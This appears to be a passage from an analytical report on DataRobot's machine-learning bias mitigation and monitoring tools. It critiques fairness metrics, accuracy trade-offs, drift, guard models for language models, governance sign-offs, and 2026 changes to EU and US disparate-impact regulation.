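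DataRobot lets users leave the protected feature out of the model's training, but rejection-option classification still needs to know a person's group to decide which way to change the decision. Guessing the group from other data doesn't solve this. *Are Two Heads the Same as One?* (2022) points out that many legal tests depend on intent, so it doesn't matter whether a system received the information or inferred it.

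Reweighing is probably safer than separate cutoffs, since it requires knowing people's groups only during training. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* (2024) covers other methods with the same advantage. For employers, the Justice Department's 2026 opinion against the EEOC's guidelines has probably made separate cutoffs even riskier. Doing nothing about bias also carries a legal risk. In *The Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff Myth in AI*, Cofone (2025) argues that companies subject to disparate impact law should have to apply fairness constraints.

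### The income demonstration

When DataRobot added bias mitigation to its software in June 2022, Bucklin demonstrated it in a company blog post (2022). Her model predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. Women's rate of favorable predictions was 0.21 times men's. She applied rejection-option classification, leaving gender out of the model's training, and the ratio rose to 0.89, above the threshold.

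Bucklin explained the first figure as meaning that for every man predicted to earn over $50,000, only 0.21 women were. This is wrong because the figure is a ratio of rates, not head counts. If the data covered 2,000 men and 1,000 women, and the model gave the favorable prediction to 20% of the men and 4.2% of the women, the ratio of rates would be 0.21, but the head counts would be 400 men and 42 women, or about 0.1 women for every man. Her 2021 walkthrough contains the same mistake.

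More seriously, the post mentions a chart of bias against accuracy but gives no accuracy figures, no error rates for men and women, and no selection rates behind the ratio. In the example above, the ratio could reach 0.89 because women's selection rate rose from 4.2% to 17.8% or because men's fell from 20% to 4.7%, and these changes would affect people very differently.

Narla got a misleading ratio in a real test of a related method, which sets a separate cutoff for each group. The test used data from Lending Club, an online lender. The original model predicted default 2.8 times as often for the poorest quarter of borrowers as for the richest. Afterward the ratio was 0.97, close to the ideal of 1. But the predicted default rate had risen from under 4% to about 40% in all four groups, though only 20% of borrowers actually defaulted. The ratio alone would not have shown this rise, part of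 which came from a change in how the software chose its cutoffs.

The demonstration does show that the software can move the metric it targets. It doesn't show that the new model was better.

### Does fairness cost accuracy?

Many researchers assume that reducing bias makes a model less accurate. *FairRF* (2026), for example, states that improving fairness generally makes a model's predictions less effective. In the white paper, Mahmoudian and her colleagues argued that when past labels reflect discrimination, part of the measured loss isn't real. If a manager turned down a qualified woman, a model that recommends her is marked wrong, so its measured accuracy falls even though the recommendation is good.

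Cofone, a law professor at Oxford, goes further and denies a general trade-off between fairness and accuracy. Models predict recorded stand-ins for what people care about. A court wants to know whether a defendant will commit another crime, but the data record only arrests, and police arrest Black suspects more readily than white ones. A model can therefore predict crime more accurately even as it predicts arrests less accurately. Cofone accepts that a trade-off can exist when three conditions hold: the definition of fairness ignores accuracy, the recorded outcome closely tracks the real one, and the recorded outcome is unbiased.

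Bucklin's demonstration probably meets all three. Proportional parity does not account for accuracy, and the data presumably record income fairly well. If fewer women than men in the data earned over $50,000, pushing the predictions toward parity would eventually mean getting some people's incomes wrong.

Cofone's argument about biased labels is strong, but his first condition is too generous to metrics based on error rates. He reasons that a metric requiring equal error rates already includes accuracy, so there is no tradeoff between fairness and accuracy. But error rates can be both equal and high, and a company can equalize them by making the model worse for the group it served best. It is also impossible to confirm from biased records alone that a correction has worked. Narla cites work by Sariola and colleagues (2026), who found that rebalancing hiring data seemed to produce parity by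 the usual measures, while data from an audit study still showed a disparity of about 10%.

The measured loss of accuracy also varies widely. On the law school data, Narla used separate cutoffs to shrink the gap between racial groups by 96% to 97% in three types of model. Accuracy fell by 15.9 percentage points in one, 14.8 in another and 1.0 in the third. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) found in experiments on four standard datasets that better accuracy reduced total unfairness, while existing mitigation methods mostly moved unfairness from one metric to another. Where possible, a company may therefore do better to improve its model for the group it serves worst than to adjust the results.

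### Who gains, who loses and which method works best

Overall accuracy also doesn't show which groups are worse off after bias mitigation. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested eight mitigation methods on data about income, crime, credit, banking and health. The table shows averages across 32 tasks for one method from each stage of intervention.

| Method | Selection rate, advantaged group | Selection rate, disadvantaged group | True positive rate, advantaged group | True positive rate, disadvantaged group |
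|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mitigation | 0.489 | 0.348 | 0.704 | 0.605 |
| Reweighing (before training) | 0.446 | 0.385 | 0.646 | 0.661 |
| Adversarial debiasing (during training) | 0.462 | 0.354 | 0.654 | 0.649 |
| Equalized odds (after training) | 0.465 | 0.392 | 0.660 | 0.631 |

All three methods helped the disadvantaged group on average but made the advantaged group worse off. Chen and colleagues also tried applying the best-performing method only to disadvantaged groups, which helped them without reducing the benefits of others. That could work for a lender able to make more loans, but not for an employer with a fixed number of jobs. It also makes the use of group membership even more explicit.

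Rejection-option classification has the better test results of DataRobot's two methods. In *Where to Intervene?*, Angelozzi and Arcolezi (2026) scored methods on a combination of fairness and predictive performance. The better of rejection-option classification and equalized odds beat the best method applied before training in 72.8% of comparisons, and the best applied during training in 79.2%. But they trained their models on artificial data with noise added for privacy, which puts methods that rely on the training data at a disadvantage. The lead may be smaller on ordinary data, and an employer or lender would have to weigh it against the method's greater legal risk.

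Sometimes the best choice is to leave the model alone. Narla applied separate cutoffs for each group to models whose selection rates differed between groups. When the gap was more than 20 percentage points, it narrowed in 9 of 14 cases, and the exceptions were due to tiny groups or to cutoffs chosen on the model's training data. When the gap was below 5 points, it widened in 3 of 4 cases. Two of those involved agricultural loans backed by the SBA, where one model's gap between types of business grew from 0.9 to 3.1 points.

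## Monitoring deployed models and assigning responsibility

A model that passes every test before launch can still become biased as the population it is used on changes. Mahmoudian wants responsibility to extend through a model's whole life and to cover more than bias. She told VentureBeat that people often link ethics directly to bias and fairness, when "it's about the whole process". Her example was a model that performs badly and harms the customers who rely on it. The wider definition is useful because such a model could pass all eight of DataRobot's fairness metrics by being equally bad for everyone.

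She also had a tactical reason, which was that some people see ethics as one group pushing its ideas onto others when it means only bias. On How AI Happens, she said that "guard rails" should cover governance and ethics as well as good practice in data science. She advised companies to have a framework and pick the processes that suit their work, which is practical but also lets a company leave out inconvenient processes.

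### How a fair model becomes biased

Bucklin's 2021 walkthrough for DataRobot followed a hiring model into use. When the company deployed it, the model showed no bias by gender. Within a few weeks, women had fallen below the fairness threshold. (Bucklin had also found women below the threshold before deployment, and she didn't explain why the problem disappeared and came back.)

She looked for a cause with a tool called Data Drift, which compares the data a model now receives with its training data. It plots how far each feature has shifted against how important the feature is to the model. Education level was important to the model and had shifted far, since new applicants tended to have more education than the people in the training data.

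This could produce bias without any change to the model. Suppose, for example, that the model selects 60% of applicants with degrees and 20% of those without.

| | Men with degrees | Women with degrees | Men selected | Women selected | Lower rate / higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **At launch** | 50% | 50% | 40% | 40% | 1.00 |
| **Only men's education rises** | 80% | 50% | 52% | 40% | 0.77 |
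| **Both groups' education rises** | 80% | 80% | 52% | 52% | 1.00 |
| **Only women's education rises** | 50% | 80% | 40% | 52% | 0.77 |

A drift chart for all applicants would show education rising in each of the last three rows, but women fall below the threshold in only one of them. Drift in an important feature is therefore a good reason to investigate, which is all Bucklin claimed. The employer would next have to compare how education changed among men and among women. It could then recalculate each group's selection rate using that group's original mix of education levels. If the gap disappeared, education would probably explain it. If not, another feature may also have drifted.

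Chance can also produce an apparent change. DataRobot's software shows results for each day, and some days may have few applicants. If 50 men and 50 women apply daily and the model selects half of each group on average, one group's selection rate will fall below 0.8 times the other's on about one day in four. If a week's applicants were pooled, this would happen less than 1% of the time. Companies can have the software email them about a model's fairness status, according to DataRobot's documentation page *Fairness tab*, but they would be wise not to act on a single day's result.

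### Checks that need actuals

Bucklin wrote that bias monitoring requires actuals, or real outcomes. The current requirement is narrower. According to *Fairness*, DataRobot documentation from May 2026, users need an association ID, which links each prediction to its eventual outcome, to upload actuals and calculate the four error metrics. DataRobot mentions no such requirement for the other four metrics, which implies that they need only predictions.

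That makes sense for proportional parity and equal parity, but by DataRobot's own formulas the two class balance metrics need actuals too.

An employer that follows Mahmoudian's advice to monitor equal representation can therefore start on the first day. A hospital that monitors error rates has to wait for outcomes, and a lender may wait years to learn whether a loan defaults. Drift in a model's inputs can give an earlier warning of some problems, but not all. A recession could make loans to restaurants riskier without changing what restaurant owners write in their applications. If women owned a larger share of the restaurants, the model's errors would shift between groups even though its inputs had not changed.

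### Outcomes that never arrive

Some actuals never arrive at all. A lender sees whether the firms it accepted repay, but not whether the firms it rejected would have repaid. In the earlier example, the model accepted 60 of 100 loan applicants. The table shows DataRobot's four error metrics with and without the 40 rejected firms:

| Metric | All 100 outcomes | Accepted firms only |
|---|---|---|
| True favorable rate | 40/50 = 80% | 40/40 = 100% |
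| True unfavorable rate | 30/50 = 60% | 0/20 = 0% |
| Favorable predictive value | 40/60 = 67% | 40/60 = 67% |
| Unfavorable predictive value | 30/40 = 75% | 0/0, undefined |

The true favorable rate would be 100% for every group, no matter how many sound firms the model had rejected, so a lender comparing firms owned by women and by men would see a perfect fairness value of 1.0. Only the favorable predictive value would remain accurate, and it covers only the firms the model approved.

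The lender could approve a random sample of the firms below its cutoff and see how many repay. In this example, three-quarters of them would default, so the information would be expensive. Credit records might show how some rejected firms repaid other lenders, but firms that found a loan elsewhere may not be typical of all those rejected.

Hiring models pose a different problem because recruiters can make the predictions come true. Bucklin's model predicts whether the employer will hire an applicant, and that outcome is known for everyone who applies. But if recruiters follow the model's recommendations, its error rates will be low even when the recommendations are biased. Performance ratings would be a more independent check, though they exist only for people who got the job.

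### Monitoring generative AI

Mahmoudian later extended the idea of monitoring to large language models, the systems behind chatbots. In the DataRobot blog post *Potential Risks of Generative AI According to NAIAC*, which cites October 2023 documents from the National AI Advisory Committee (NAIAC), she described "guard" models that run alongside a language model. These guards can keep the model on topic, detect private data, and identify and reduce bias and toxic language. She also quoted the committee's view that arguments about existential risk should not distract from AI's existing risks.

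Guard models suit free-form text, which often has no favorable outcome for a fairness metric to count. But a guard can make more mistakes about some groups than others, so it needs testing too. Mahmoudian gave no results on how well the guards detect bias. The post also describes using a second model, which learns from user feedback, to score a language model's answers for correctness. The second model learns nothing from users who give no feedback, which resembles the lender's problem.

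### Risk levels and sign-offs

Monitoring helps only if someone has to act on the results. The 2021 white paper that Mahmoudian co-wrote proposes a governance scheme with three risk levels and limits on losses at each level. It also calls for impact assessments, sign-offs, and human decisions in high-risk cases. An impact assessment describes in writing whom a system affects and how it might harm them, which gives the person signing off something specific to approve or reject.

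Loss limits are easy to apply when the harm is financial and falls on the company. They work less well for a rejected applicant, whose loss may never appear in the employer's accounts. A company that counted only its own losses could put a hiring model in the lowest risk level. European law instead classifies AI systems by their use, and treats those for employment and credit assessment as high-risk.

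The human safeguards can fail too. At St George's medical school, the bias came from the selection panel. A panel member asked to approve the screening program would have seen that its scores closely matched the panel's own, and might well have been reassured. Reviewing decisions one at a time can also miss bias, because each rejection can look reasonable even when rejection rates differ sharply between groups.

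Companies also approve selection methods without good evidence. *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (Burrows, 2026) describes a trucking company that rejected women as drivers based on a test that it could not show was job-related. Many of the women had already done the work successfully. The women got relief in 2021 because the EEOC, which Burrows chaired until 2025, took up the case.

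Outsiders have found possible bias in deployed software too. AIwire's *AI Bias Struggles Continue Within Organizations* (2022) recounts an investigation of PredPol, a tool that predicts where crimes will happen. Reporters from The Markup and Gizmodo found that it predicted more crime in areas with fewer white residents. The company's chief executive disputed the findings.

The white paper's scheme is probably better than having no review, but none of these cases tested it. The cases do suggest that the people signing off should see results for each group, and that some of these reviewers should come from outside the team that built the model.

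### The COVID-19 simulation

Mahmoudian's best-known impact statement accompanied a simulation of the COVID-19 pandemic. According to VentureBeat, the US government used her research on modeling risk levels to improve its forecasts, and Moderna used it for vaccine trials. Eric Hargan, then deputy secretary of the Department of Health and Human Services, said she was "instrumental" in making the simulation's predictions fair and unbiased. He also said her team's impact statement "broke new ground in AI public policy" and was being considered as a model for legislation.

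Her colleague Sally Embrey described DataRobot's pandemic work in more detail in Healthcare Digital's *DataRobot*. A vaccine trial needs some participants to catch the disease so researchers can compare vaccine and placebo recipients. DataRobot forecast surges in small areas 8 to 12 weeks ahead, which gave recruiters time to open trial sites before infections peaked. Early volunteers were mostly white health care workers, so the forecasts also helped recruiters focus on areas with large minority populations. The notes for Embrey's episode of the podcast Empowered Patient (2021) list the National Institutes of Health and the Food and Drug Administration among the models' users.

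These accounts make it likely that agencies used DataRobot's forecasts, but they provide much less evidence about fairness. Embrey did not mention Mahmoudian or the impact statement, and she gave no figures on whether the trials became more diverse. Hargan was in a good position to know how his department used the work, but he praised it without giving any measurements.

There appears to be no published evaluation of the simulation's fairness. One could compare its forecasts with later case counts in areas with different racial makeups, and in rural and urban areas. However, areas with little testing record fewer cases, so a forecast could match the records there and still miss many infections.

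### The 2022 bias survey

In 2021, DataRobot worked with the World Economic Forum and academics to survey more than 350 technology managers, data scientists and others in the United States and United Kingdom about AI bias. All worked at organizations that used AI or planned to. In January 2022, the company reported that 36% of the organizations had suffered problems or a direct business impact from AI bias (DataRobot, 2022). Of these, 62% said they had lost revenue, 61% had lost customers, 43% had lost employees and 35% had paid legal fees. Only 6% reported damage to their brand or a media backlash, although Mahmoudian had told VentureBeat that companies feared a bad headline.

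According to DataRobot, 77% of organizations had a bias or algorithm test in place before they discovered bias. The company's announcement doesn't specify whether this is 77% of everyone surveyed or of the organizations that had found bias. The figure suggests that having a test is not enough to prevent bias, though the tests did not necessarily fail, since some organizations may have used them to discover the problem. Still, AIwire reported that about a quarter of organizations were "extremely confident" that they could detect bias, and another 45% were "very confident".

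The survey also found that 81% of respondents thought government regulation would help define and prevent AI bias, while 45% feared it would raise costs and make AI harder to adopt. These figures record managers' opinions, and DataRobot sells software to address AI bias. They are better evidence of companies' worry about bias than of how much harm it had caused.

### Regulation as clarification

Mahmoudian supports regulation because it makes clear what companies must do. In 2021 she told VentureBeat that companies were trying to deal with bias but faced "gray areas" and had no common standards. She praised the European Union's attempt, in its proposed rules, to define high-risk uses and set out what companies must do about them, such as assessments and audits. She also argued that clear rules would reduce companies' risk.

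She told EE Times that the federal government should provide a foundation, including basic privacy rights, according to her profile on Qwoted, a site that lists expert sources. The notes to her episode of the Regulating AI podcast, *Educating Society on Responsible Use of AI*, mention the need for flexible and adaptable laws. Flexibility helps laws keep up with the technology, but it can bring back the gray areas she wanted regulation to remove.

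The European rules she praised are now law, but most companies with high-risk systems don't have to follow them yet. An amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026 postponed the requirements for many of these systems, including those used in employment, education and credit, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Leaseurope (2026), a leasing industry association, reports that the requirements for stand-alone systems moved from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, and that those for AI built into products will apply from August 2, 2028.

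The amendment also gives companies a wider legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, according to the law firm Orrick in *EU AI Act Update* (2026). This could matter more to bias testing than the delay, because the tests depend on such data.

In the United States, federal agencies have largely abandoned disparate impact as a basis for discrimination cases. In 2026, the Education Department rescinded its disparate impact rule (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026), and the health department stopped using disparate impact under Title VI, the civil rights law for federally funded programs (KFF, *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination*, 2026). The Federal Trade Commission also renounced such cases (Law360, *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*).

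The EEOC decided to stop investigations based on disparate impact, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*. Commissioner Kalpana Kotagal objected that employers increasingly use AI tools that can contain biases. By October 2026, the agency had submitted for White House review a proposal to withdraw the hiring guidelines behind the four-fifths rule, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. No final vote appears to have followed by early December. The EEOC also has fewer people to enforce any rule. Its staffing was at the lowest level in more than 40 years, according to the Human Rights Watch report *Remedies Abandoned* (Walk, 2026).

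Employers can still lose a disparate impact case because the Justice Department's June opinion does not have the force of law, as Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) explains. Burrows argues that the opinion also misreads the statute, which prohibits only unjustified disparities and protects workers of every race and sex. Even if she is right, an employer that could justify a disparity might still adjust its hiring by race for fear of being sued, which is what concerns the Justice Department.

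American companies therefore have less of the clarity that Mahmoudian wanted. Bias testing could still matter in court, even on the Justice Department's view of the law. Under that view, people who sue must show that a specific practice caused the disparity and identify an equally effective alternative that would produce a smaller one. An employer that compares several models before choosing one may create that evidence. If it rejected an equally accurate model with a smaller gap between groups, its test results could help the applicants suing it.
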